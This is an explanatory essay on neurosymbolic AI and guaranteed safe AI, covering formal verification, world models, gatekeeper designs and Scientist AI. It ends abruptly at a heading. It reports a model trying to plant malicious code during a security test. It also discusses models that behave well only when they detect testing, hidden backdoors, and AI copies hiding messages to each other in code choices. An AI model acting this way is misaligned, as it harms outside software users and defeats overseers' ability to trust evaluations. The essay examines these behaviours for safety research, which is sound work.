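# Neurosymbolic architectures and guaranteed safe AI

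## Background: neural networks, symbols and safety guarantees

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit symbols and rules, such as logic, programs or proofs. Researchers have worked on this combination for decades, often to make systems more accurate or able to learn from less data. Some now propose it as a way to make AI safe. Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of such proposals in which an advanced AI system would come with a mathematical argument that its effects stay within stated limits. Judging these proposals requires knowing something about what networks and symbols each contribute and what a guarantee can cover.

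### What a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To classify a picture of a handwritten digit, the network multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds the results, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the new numbers to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces a number for each of the ten digits. These numbers sum to 1, and engineers read them as probabilities.

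Nobody sets the weights by hand. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, describe the standard training loop. The computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates the network's outputs and measures their distance from the right answers with a loss function. For digits, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer: about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. Calculus then gives the direction in which to nudge each weight so that the loss falls:

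new weights = old weights − λ × (gradient of the loss)

Here λ is a small number that sets the step size. The loop repeats over many batches. An end-to-end neural system learns its whole behaviour from input to output in this way, with no hand-specified symbolic stage.

The loss depends only on the outputs, so training keeps any arrangement of weights that gives good outputs, whether or not a person could read it. If the network uses a regularity such as "a seven has a bar across the top", that regularity is spread across thousands of multiplications rather than stored in a single weight, and the same weights also help to recognise eights. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls the strategies that the company's language models learn "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The intermediate results are no easier to read. As raw lists of numbers they mean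 nothing to a human reader, so *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates them into English. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) calls extracting symbolic knowledge from large language models daunting, "if not impossible".

That view may be too pessimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B in which roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata offers the 90% figure as a rough indication within a working hypothesis, and it changes with the threshold for what counts as one job.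 *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, also finds that short descriptions fit neurons well. In a separate study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Still, labeling individual neurons falls far short of finding a rule for how the network behaves. Even if we know that a neuron responds to mentions of the Titanic, we can't predict from that how the model will answer the next question about ships, because the answer depends on how thousands of neurons combine. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain such mechanisms fully. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it has shifted much of its effort to work that can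 help safety within 6 to 18 months.

### What a symbolic system is

In a symbolic system the knowledge takes the form of written statements, and a general procedure draws conclusions from them. A logic program is a set of if-then rules over relations that a computer can run to do this. Manhaeve and colleagues use a textbook example about a burglar alarm, whose rules fit on three lines:

```
alarm :- earthquake.
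alarm :- burglary.
calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". Under these rules, a burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm, and any person X calls if the alarm goes off and X hears it. If we add the facts that there is a burglary and that Mary hears the alarm, it follows that the alarm goes off and Mary calls.

Anyone who thinks the third rule is wrong, because some people hear alarms and ignore them, can point to the line and change it. The inference is also sound, meaning that it never draws a false conclusion from true rules and facts. But soundness doesn't guarantee that the rules and facts are true. If the alarm's battery is flat, the second rule is false, and the program will conclude that the alarm rang when it didn't. The program also can't derive the fact `burglary` from a camera image, so a person or another system has to supply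 it.

The symbolic tradition produced early language programs that worked within narrow domains, such as ELIZA in the 1960s and SHRDLU soon after. The neural tradition runs from the perceptron of 1958 through the training methods of the 1980s to today's large generative models. Researchers have tried to combine the two since at least the late 1980s. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet) describes a field that alternates between emphasizing neural and symbolic methods, with calls to integrate them whenever one reaches its limits.

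### Putting the two together

The simplest way to combine neural networks and symbolic rules is to let a network supply the facts. DeepProbLog, a language introduced by Manhaeve and colleagues, can add handwritten digits with one rule: the sum of two images is Z if the first image shows X, the second shows Y, and Z is X + Y. The network only recognises digits. Its output feeds a neural predicate, a logical symbol whose truth or probability comes from a neural network. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 that the first image shows a 3 and 0.8 that the second shows a 5, that pair contributes 0.72 to the probability that the sum is 8. The system then adds the contributions of 4 and 4, 2 and 6, and so on. Training uses pairs of images labelled only with their correct sums. Because the program already contains the rule for addition, the trained system extends to numbers of several digits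 without further training.

Many designs share this pattern. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, complain of an "alphabet soup" of systems with no agreed definition, and propose one. Take every possible assignment of true and false to the symbols. Multiply a logical term, which in the simplest case is 1 if the formula holds under that assignment and 0 if it does not, by a belief term, the weight that the network attaches to the assignment. Then add up the products:

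F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) × b(φ, ω), summed over all assignments ω

In the alarm example, suppose burglary has a probability of 0.1, earthquake 0.2, and Mary hearing the alarm 0.5, all independent. The alarm sounds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the probabilities of the assignments in which Mary calls add up to 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14. A neural network processing camera footage could supply the burglary probability, instead of a person.

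Other researchers define the field differently. D'Avila Garcez considers its core to be translation in both directions between networks and symbolic descriptions, and a language model does not qualify merely because its inputs and outputs are symbols. Mättas and colleagues require an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations that take a direct part in training or inference. Their definition includes a chatbot that writes a formal query for a reasoning program to execute, but not one that looks things up in a search engine. In the broad sense, a neurosymbolic system is any system that combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, which includes a general language model whose proofs are checked by a separate program.

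### The RAIL principles

The term "neurosymbolic" covers many kinds of system, so it helps to ask how a given system combines its parts. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four scales for this purpose: Reasoning, Assurances, Interfacing and Learning. The paper is by seventeen researchers and draws on a seminar at Dagstuhl in November 2025.

| Principle | One end of the scale | The other end |
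|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Implicit pattern-matching inside a network | Formal logical deduction |
| Assurances | Requires external validation | Verified by design |
| Interfacing (between people and system) | Lists of numbers | Symbols with an exact meaning |
| Learning | None: experts write all the knowledge | Continual, with rules and data revising each other |

A system's reasoning can be legible without its outputs being guaranteed correct, and the reverse is also possible. AnyBURL, a program that learns rules from databases of biomedical facts, finds statements such as "if a drug targets a gene, and the gene is associated with a symptom, the drug treats the symptom". A doctor can read and dispute the rule, but nothing guarantees that the predicted treatment works. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for mathematical proofs, and software checks every proof it produces, but the system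 cannot explain why it tried one intermediate step rather than another.

The Assurances scale matters most for safety. Chiatti and colleagues divide it into five levels. The lowest, "requires external validation", applies to a network that engineers trained without any stated requirement, so anyone who wants to know how it behaves has to examine it from outside.

The next step, "relaxed constraints", turns a logical requirement into a smooth score that training can increase. A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the requirement is met, as an example from De Smet and De Raedt shows. The rule is that happiness requires a coffee or a publication. In one common fuzzy logic, where truth comes in degrees, the rule is fully satisfied when "happy" is fully true and "coffee" and "publication" are each half true, because the two halves add up to 1. But if only values above 0.5 are then counted as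 true, the person is happy with neither a coffee nor a publication, which violates the rule.

The third level, "mixed constraint handling", treats some requirements as soft and others as hard. Chiatti and colleagues place shield layers here, which give forbidden outputs zero probability, although a correctly built shield rules out violations altogether and could equally be ranked higher. "Verified ex-post" means that a separate procedure checks the network or its results after training. "Verified by design" means that the architecture itself makes violations impossible. This is also the aim of a constraint layer, a final network layer whose every output satisfies a given formula.

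Even the top step depends on choosing the right requirement. Some networks for physics conserve energy by construction. If engineers apply one to a pendulum with friction but don't model the friction, it will still conserve energy and so predict the motion wrongly. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that such assurances rely on the assumed structure and can degrade when it is wrong. They add that commercial products already surround networks with ordinary code that enforces rules, but that this code is mostly informal and assurances remain the hardest of the four principles for industry.

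### Specifications, tests and proofs

A formal specification is a requirement written in a language exact enough for a computer to evaluate. Chiatti and colleagues list typical forms, which require that a system never enters an unsafe state, that it reaches a desired state within a given time, or that it always reaches a target set of states from given starting conditions. Each is meaningful only once "unsafe" or "desired" has been defined.

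An AI system might send dose commands to an insulin pump, with the specification that no single command exceeds 10 units. One way to test the control program is to run it on a few thousand combinations of blood-sugar reading and meal size and check the resulting commands. If each input is a 32-bit number, there are about 18 quintillion combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. Testers therefore check only a sample, and can miss a fault that occurs in the other cases.

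A proof can cover every input at once. Suppose the last line of the program sends the pump whichever is smaller, the calculated dose or 10. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds either of them, so no command exceeds 10. The proof holds even if an unreadable neural network calculates the dose. Proving something about the inside of the network would be far harder. This is an example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case the model covers. The example also shows a weakness, because a pump that never delivers insulin meets the specification too.

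Real proofs run to many thousands of steps, and people make mistakes in them. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software in which people or AI systems write proofs and a small program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows by one of a fixed set of rules. Checking a proof is routine, even though finding it can take ingenuity and a great deal of computing. AlphaProof's opaque choices don't undermine its results, because a bad guess doesn't produce a proof that Lean accepts. Soundness has a corresponding meaning for verifiers. A sound verifier never approves a system that lacks the property, though it may fail to approve one that has it. People still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses what they meant.

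### Three things a guarantee can cover

The insulin pump can carry three quite different guarantees.

The weakest guarantee concerns the **form of an output**. Software can restrict a language model to text that fits a given grammar, so that every reply is a well-formed dose command, but a well-formed command such as "Deliver 400 units" can still be unsafe.

A guarantee about the **behaviour of a program** covers what the code does on every input, as with the limit of 10 units. It depends on an accurate description of the programming language and on hardware that executes the code correctly. Engineers built both, so they have a fair chance of describing them exactly.

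The patient cares about an outcome in the world, which is blood sugar that stays within a safe range. A proof about code alone can't guarantee that outcome. It also needs a mathematical description of how the patient's body responds to insulin, how far the sensor drifts, and what happens if the patient skips lunch. The proof then shows that if the description is right, the outcome follows, either with certainty or with some minimum probability. If the description is wrong, the patient is unprotected even though the proof is still valid.

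These guarantees are easy to confuse because the word "verified" fits all of them. Mättas and colleagues stress in their survey that guarantees are "property- and assumption-scoped, not global safety claims". Mathematics is the easiest case because a theorem is already a formal object, so proving it doesn't require a model of something physical, such as a patient. Success in mathematics is good evidence that AI systems can produce proofs that pass a machine check, but much weaker evidence that anyone can write an accurate model of a hospital or a power grid.

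### The dispute

Researchers disagree mainly about how far guarantees can extend from outputs and programs to outcomes. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI want to surround or replace neural networks with a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that connects them, because they think tests alone cannot justify trust in very capable systems. Defenders of end-to-end neural systems reply that these systems will outperform hybrid designs, and that what people most want to protect cannot be expressed in symbols. Others take a middle position, in which general neural systems write the models, specifications and proofs, and a small program that people can trust does the checking.

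## The case for guaranteed safe AI

The main statement of the case for guarantees is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and twelve other researchers. Several of them had been pursuing similar ideas separately. Co-author Ben Goldhaber recalls in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that they noticed the overlap around the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England. The paper describes what their plans have in common, so it covers a family of designs and leaves open many choices about how to build each part.

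### Why testing might not suffice

Companies mostly judge the safety of AI systems by testing them. They put a model in many situations, look for bad behaviour and train the model again to remove what they find. Dalrymple and colleagues want to keep such tests, but they don't think tests alone can justify putting a very capable system in charge of something like a power grid.

Part of the problem with testing is the number of trials required. Suppose a grid operator will accept at most one serious failure per million decisions. If testers run n independent trials and see no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so they need about three million trials without a failure. A fast simulator might make that practical, but the calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use and that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use.

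Nora Ammann, another co-author, gives reasons in the interview to doubt both assumptions. A powerful system changes the world around it, so it encounters situations that nobody sampled. For instance, if thousands of firms let the same AI trade electricity, prices will stop following the patterns in the testers' data. An AI may also hide its faults during tests. It may have learned to do so, or it may contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave only under particular conditions.

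Recent work shows that it can be hard to tell whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed it is being tested. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to get malicious code into a real, unrelated software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, also from Anthropic, in none.

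The newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of this apparently rapid progress comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. This doesn't prove that the newer models would attack outside a test, and more realistic simulations might settle the question. But for now, a score of zero is weaker evidence than it appears. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Guaranteed safe AI applies a similar idea to real use.

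Ammann takes civil engineering as her model for a better standard. By her account, about a quarter of the bridges of the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while engineers today can put the chance that a particular bridge collapses in the next ten years below one in a million, as long as nobody exceeds its load limit. They use a theory of loads and materials to calculate what the bridge can bear, then add a margin, rather than estimating the risk by testing a million copies.

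The comparison with bridges explains the ambition well, but it makes guaranteeing AI safety look easier than it is. Engineers understand steel far better than anyone understands an economy or a hospital. And unlike a bridge, a capable AI might search for gaps in the engineers' calculations if a gap helped it complete its task.

### The definition

Definition 3.1 of the paper covers any AI system that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components together: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a proof certificate, or some comparable evidence that others can audit, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. In its simplest probabilistic form the guarantee looks like this:

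P(outcome satisfies S, given plan π in world model M) ≥ 1 − δ

Here π is what the AI will do, S is the specification, M is the world model and δ is the highest probability of failure that people will tolerate. For the bridge, δ would be one in a million.

The definition also allows several world models or specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, and these two options can give different guarantees. Suppose a delivery robot's plan has a failure probability of 0.0001 if the floor is dry and 0.02 if it is wet. If the guarantee has to hold for each model in the set, the engineers can promise only 0.02. If they instead assign a probability of 0.9 to the floor being dry, the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.002. The second figure is about ten times lower, but it depends on the 0.9 being right.

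A safety specification can forbid the system to copy itself to other computers, change its own code or communicate outside certain channels. It need not describe everything people value, and the AI need not try to maximise it. Engineers can state the task separately, as reaching a goal while avoiding the states that the specification rules out. A specification that forbids an outcome, such as dangerously low blood sugar, also needs a world model, as in the insulin pump example.

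Ammann stresses that this world model is separate from whatever the AI has learned about the world, so nobody has to extract it from the network's weights. That is a large part of the proposal's appeal, because the guarantee can hold even if interpretability researchers never learn to read the AI's intentions. People instead have to understand the model, the specification and the evidence that connects them.

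### The gatekeeper

In a typical GS AI design, a powerful AI proposes actions or plans to a gatekeeper instead of acting on the world directly. The gatekeeper contains the verifier, which uses the world model to work out what a proposal could lead to and checks the results against the specification. If the verifier can't establish that the risk is low enough, the gatekeeper blocks the proposal.

If the gatekeeper rejects a proposed action, a coding assistant can just try again, but an aircraft in flight can't wait for a new proposal. The design therefore includes a backup controller that is simpler and more cautious than the AI and that engineers understand well. A runtime monitor also compares incoming measurements with the world model's predictions. If they disagree, the proof may no longer apply, and the monitor can switch control to the backup.

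Control engineers call this combination of an advanced controller and a trusted backup a simplex architecture. In the "black-box" version, nobody analyses the inside of the advanced controller, which could be a neural network of any size. The verifier needs to prove only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next short action, not that the network will stay safe forever.

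This works by induction. At the start, the backup can keep the system safe. The gatekeeper approves an action only if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. If no later proposal passes the check, the backup takes over from a state that the previous check showed it could keep safe. A series of short proofs can thus protect a system for as long as it runs, provided the world model stays accurate and each check finishes in time.

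### An example from driving

Autonomous driving is one of the paper's examples, and a simplified case with invented numbers shows how the components work together. A car is travelling 30 metres behind another on a motorway, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Every half second, a neural network proposes the car's next action.

The world model consists of the laws of motion and two braking limits. The rear car can always slow down by at least 5 metres per second every second, and the front car can slow down by at most 8. The model allows for anything the front car might do within its limit, without predicting what its driver will do. The safety specification is that the cars never touch. The backup controller brakes as hard as it can.

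For each proposal, the verifier checks the worst case, in which the front car immediately brakes at full force. A vehicle with speed v and braking rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the front car stops after 20²/16 = 25 metres. With the 30-metre gap, the rear car has 55 metres to stop.

Suppose the network proposes holding the current speed. The car will cover 10 metres in the next half second and, if the backup then takes over, another 20²/10 = 40 metres before it stops. The total is 50 metres, so the gatekeeper approves the proposal. Suppose instead that the network proposes speeding up by 3 metres per second every second. The car will cover 10.4 metres, reach 21.5 metres per second and need another 46.2 metres to stop. The total of 56.6 metres is too far, so the gatekeeper rejects the proposal and the backup brakes. The verifier can check each proposal without an explanation of why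 the network made it.

The 30 metres may itself be a neural network's estimate from camera images. If that estimate can be wrong by up to 3 metres, the verifier has to assume a gap of 27 metres, and holding speed still passes. If the error can be as large as 6 metres, holding speed fails. A world model for driving therefore has to cover the sensors as well as the road, and somebody has to justify the assumed limit on the network's error.

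On ice, the braking limit is wrong. If the car can slow by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 100 metres to stop instead of 40, and the cars collide despite the proof. A runtime monitor might prevent this if it detects that light braking slows the car less than the model predicts, and the car then slows down gently. But the warning has to come early, because the backup relies on the same tyres. Engineers could assume icy roads everywhere, which would make the model a sound over-approximation (one that includes everything that can happen, and possibly more), but then the car would have to stay 85 metres back at all times.

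Pedestrians are harder still. Someone standing 2 metres from the car's path who can move at 3 metres per second in any direction could be in front of the car in two thirds of a second. If the specification requires the car to have stopped by then, a car with a half-second delay and the original brakes could pass at no more than about 0.8 metres per second, which is slower than walking pace. Some advocates of GS AI think the approach is most likely to fail in this way, with the system doing almost nothing. Driving in a town would need a less strict guarantee based on how often people step into the road, so the model would again have to include human behaviour.

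### How errors in the world model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that no world model is perfect, and they show how a limit on its errors carries over to the guarantee. Let e be the highest probability that the model is wrong at any one step, whatever has happened before. The model is right about the first step with a probability of at least 1 − e. If it was right about the first, it is right about the second with a probability of at least 1 − e too, and so on. A proof that covers n steps therefore holds in reality with a probability of at least

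(1 − e)ⁿ

| Chance of error per step | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.37 |

At two decisions per second, as in the driving example, 1,000 steps take a little over eight minutes and a million take almost six days. A model that is right 99.9% of the time supports only a very weak guarantee over eight minutes. For a 0.999 chance of a year of continuous driving without error, the chance of error per step would have to be below about one in 60 billion.

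These figures are lower limits, so 0.37 means that the proof alone can't exclude a 63% chance of a crash. The actual chance is probably lower, because most errors in a model of the road don't lead to a crash.

To use this calculation, engineers also need to know e. They can test the world model by comparing its predictions with what they observe, but by the earlier arithmetic, they need about three million observed steps without a mismatch to be confident that e is below one in a million. GS AI thus moves part of the testing problem from the AI to the world model. This is still progress, because an AI might behave differently when someone is checking it, and there is no reason to expect that of a world model. Engineers can also use established science to justify the world model, as they do for bridges. But the estimate of e has to hold in situations that the AI's own actions create, and past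 data may contain few of those.

As a partial remedy, the paper suggests approving a system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. This keeps n small for each proof. The daily probabilities still multiply, however, so the combined probability over a year changes only if engineers use the breaks between periods to correct the model or to stop a system that no longer matches it.

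### Three scales

GS AI designs differ in how ambitious each component is, so Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component on a separate scale. Options higher on a scale would make a system safer if they could be built.

| Component | Level 0 | In between | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No explicit model | Learned simulators, then causal models that experts audit, then models proved to agree with physical laws | A proof that holds in every possible world |
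| Safety specification (0–7) | No specification | Learned judgements of what is acceptable, then formal definitions that people can inspect | Everything that all people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative result | Various kinds of testing, then estimates and limits on the probability of failure | A proof that the system meets the specification |

A system at level 0 on any of the scales doesn't meet the definition, because one of the components is missing. The lower levels of the verifier scale don't qualify either, since a list of passed tests is not a guarantee. So an ordinary chatbot doesn't count as GS AI, even if it has passed extensive testing by its developer.

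Above those levels, the strength of the guarantee varies a lot. A verifier near the top gives a sound limit, meaning that the true probability of failure in the model can't be higher than the stated number. Methods somewhat lower give only an asymptotic guarantee. Their estimates come as close as one likes to the right answer if they run for long enough, but may still be far off when an operator has to decide. ARIA, a British research agency that funds work on such systems, aims for levels 7 to 9 and accepts asymptotic methods if they include adversarial training, which means training against inputs chosen to cause errors.

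The highest levels mostly mark the ends of the scales. No useful system could be safe in every possible world, since in some worlds pressing any button causes a disaster. Writing down everything that everyone wants in every context would solve a much larger problem than the safety of one system.

The scales also show that much of a GS AI system doesn't have to be symbolic. The AI that makes the proposals can be entirely neural. An AI can also help write the world model and the specification, and search for the proof. The world model may even contain neural networks, for example to represent how a soft material bends. But the safety claim itself has to be explicit, including the model, the specification, the probability, and the evidence that others can check.

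A learned simulator, near the bottom of the world-model scale, is a mathematical object, so a verifier can in principle prove things about it, but an engineer who inspects it finds only weights. Models at the higher levels replace the weights with causes and effects that an expert can dispute line by line. Defenders generally want human experts to write this kind of model with help from narrow AI tools. If an untrusted AI wrote a world model that nobody could read, it could leave out the dangers it intended to exploit.

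### Translating code, and hidden messages

Another of the paper's examples, code translation, avoids most of the difficulties of driving. An AI has to rewrite an old program in a safer programming language. The world model is a mathematical definition of what each language's instructions do. The specification might require the new program to give the same output as the old one for every valid input and never read or write memory that it shouldn't. The AI supplies the translation with a proof, which a small program checks. If the check fails, the company keeps the old program and the AI tries again, so a failure only delays the translation.

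As with the pump's control program, the model has to describe only things that people built. But verifying the program's behaviour doesn't prevent steganography, the hiding of information in innocent-looking material. Many different translations are correct, and an AI could hide a message to another copy of itself in its choice among them, for instance in the order of instructions or the names of variables.

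Defenders of guaranteed safe AI propose to verify that a solution is unique as well as correct. If only one answer is possible, the AI can either give it or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. With 1,023 permitted answers and the option of declining, it could send 10 bits per task, or about 1,250 characters of text over 1,000 tasks. Proving uniqueness is often impractical, so defenders would also accept a weaker limit on how much information the choice can carry. For code translation, a simple program could put the variable names and layout into a standard form before anyone uses the result, which would remove the easiest ways to hide information.

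### What guaranteed safe AI does not attempt

Defenders of GS AI don't expect it to produce a safe chatbot, because conversation is too open for anyone to formally define which replies are harmful. They also exclude problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. An electricity company can predict the total demand of a million homes quite well, but not when one family will switch on the oven. The approach fits best where the science is solid and small disturbances don't grow into large ones, such as in controlling power grids and some supply chains. One suggested task is having robots install solar panels without harming animals or damaging buildings, while talking to people only through a fixed script.

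GS AI also doesn't try to give an AI good goals. Its defenders describe it as containment, in which people assume that the AI may be hostile and still try to get useful work out of it. They have in mind systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm and might manipulate people or copy themselves to other computers, but can't discover and exploit new physics by thought alone. This limit makes sense because a world model based on known physics would leave out whatever the AI had discovered.

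Despite the name, the proposal isn't a promise of certainty. Goldhaber's example of a useful result is a one-in-a-million chance that an AI's plans for a power system go outside the specification. He and Ammann see GS AI as one of several protections that society should use together.

Defenders argue that such a limited method could still matter if the greatest danger comes from general systems. They say one general procedure for writing models, specifications and proofs could produce many narrow applications, which together would cover a lot of valuable work. If some of those applications secured power grids and other critical software against attack, a dangerous AI elsewhere would also have fewer ways to cause harm. This argument is plausible for software, but it does less to address the worry about general systems themselves, since a company that can sell a capable chatbot without a guarantee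 has little reason to stop.

Regulation or agreements between rivals could supply the missing reason, and guarantees would have an advantage over tests in both cases. A government can check a proof for itself, but to trust another country's safety tests, it has to believe that the testers were competent and honest, and it may also have to see the model. Using cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs, one side could show that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computing without revealing what it was training. The other side would still need to know that the proof applied to the system actually running and that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

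## Two other designs: verified code in place of networks, and a cautious scientist AI

The gatekeeper design keeps a powerful neural network and checks its output. Two of the researchers behind the GS AI paper have proposed designs that change what the network is used for. Max Tegmark, with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, wants to use networks only for learning and then deploy ordinary code with a proof that it is safe. Yoshua Bengio wants to train a network that only estimates probabilities and to block any action whose estimated risk is too high.

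### Replacing the network with code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) attribute the success of neural networks to how they are trained. The gradient of the loss guides every step of training, whereas searching through all possible programs for a good one is very slow because nothing indicates which change to try next. This advantage matters only during training. Once trained, the network is one of many ways to carry out a calculation, and they expect conventional code to do the same work just as efficiently.

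Their plan is to have AI discover algorithms and knowledge, have AI rewrite these as proof-carrying code, and build chips and operating systems that run nothing else. Proof-carrying code is software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. George Necula introduced the idea in the 1990s to prove modest properties, such as that a program never treats a number as text. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would be allowed to write the code and the proof but never the proof checker. The checker can be very small. One for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python.

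The hardware is meant to stop deliberate misuse. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, but the altered model would be useless if every powerful chip required a proof of safety before running it. Tegmark and Omohundro would put similar checks into drones and DNA synthesis machines. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, manufacture it and spread it by drone. The design software, data centre, DNA laboratory and drones would each need a proof of safety to operate, and blocking any one of them could stop the attack.

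This is the least developed part of the plan. A proof that nobody can tamper with a chip needs a model of everything an attacker could physically do. Tegmark and Omohundro list this as an open research problem. A chip could erase its cryptographic keys when its sensors detect tampering, but then an attacker could disable it by setting off the sensors. The scheme also needs a worldwide standard, since one manufacturer making powerful chips without the check would undermine it.

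Tegmark and Omohundro call their plan the only path to controllable AI. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in all models of a theory. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI may find it. The logic is right for a machine we can describe completely, but the conclusion is too strong. An attacker could guess a 256-bit key on the first attempt, so nobody can prove that a break-in is impossible, but the chance is too small to matter. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. A small probability of failure, as in the GS AI definition, is a more realistic goal.

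### Getting the code out

There are two ways to turn what a network has learned into code. A language model could write the code directly, much as a physicist writes down equations for how objects fall. Tegmark and Omohundro feared that only an AI with human-level general ability could do this for everything it knows, and that by then it might be too late. Alternatively, another AI could work out the algorithm from the trained network's weights.

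Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, tried the alternative on a small scale in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). They trained recurrent networks, which read a list one element at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. For each task, their program looked for the smallest network that made no errors, then simplified that network's weights. It grouped the hidden states into clusters, interpreted the clusters as bits or whole numbers, and searched for the shortest formulas that reproduced each step.

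When a network had learned to add binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters, which correspond to the four combinations of two bits. One bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry. With clearer variable names, the core of the extracted program is:

```
carry = 0
for c, d in zip(s, t):
    digit = c ^ d ^ carry
    carry = (c + d + carry) > 1
```

The sign `^` gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. The program is the carrying method taught in school, applied to binary. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the program adds any binary numbers correctly, including those outside the test set. They did the proof by hand, but the example shows the whole plan on a small scale. A network learned the algorithm, and the final product is four lines of verified code with no network in it.

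The method solved 32 of the benchmark's 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved 30 in up to three attempts when given examples of inputs and outputs. The extraction method solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, but missed 11 that GPT-4 Turbo solved. The comparison somewhat favors extraction, because Michaud and colleagues had removed every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. Even so, the method couldn't recover a program for finding the smallest number so far. Some failures occurred because noise put a few wrong entries in the table of steps. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network stored information as a continuous quantity that didn't fall into clusters.

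The search also grows quickly with the number of bits, because the program tries every way of matching clusters to combinations of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. A more efficient search could test fewer, but a large language model has billions of weights, and there is no reason to expect it to store its knowledge in a handful of bits.

Later work has mostly moved towards explaining parts of networks rather than replacing them. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), which cites Michaud and colleagues, deals with attention, the mechanism language models use to draw on earlier words. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team has made a similar shift,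 which Lindsey attributes partly to a growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and catch it as it happens. Replacing a network with extracted code requires a nearly complete account of the network, because code that reproduces only the parts we understand won't do the network's job.

Even perfect extraction might not help with the tasks for which networks matter most. There is a short program for addition, but perhaps none for recognising a pedestrian or translating a poem. If the shortest program has millions of lines of special cases, it will be about as hard to verify as the network. Someone also has to specify what to prove, and nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian. The other method, in which a language model writes the code directly, has advanced much faster since 2023 but has the same problem with specifications.

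### An AI that only predicts

Bengio keeps the neural network and tries to ensure that it has no goals. Companies first train language models to imitate people, who have goals, and then reward the models for answers that users approve of. Bengio worries that both steps might produce a system that pursues aims nobody specified. His alternative, Scientist AI, would estimate how probable statements are, including statements such as "this action will injure someone", without choosing its answers for their effects.

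A system that only predicts can still serve as a guardrail for one that acts. Like the gatekeeper, it would block an action if its estimate of harm exceeded a threshold. But several theories may fit the data equally well and disagree about the danger. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule the member who is right. Letting the most worried member decide ensures that the committee never underestimates the risk, but it may then refuse almost everything. The researchers look for a mathematical rule between these extremes.

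### The harm bound, step by step

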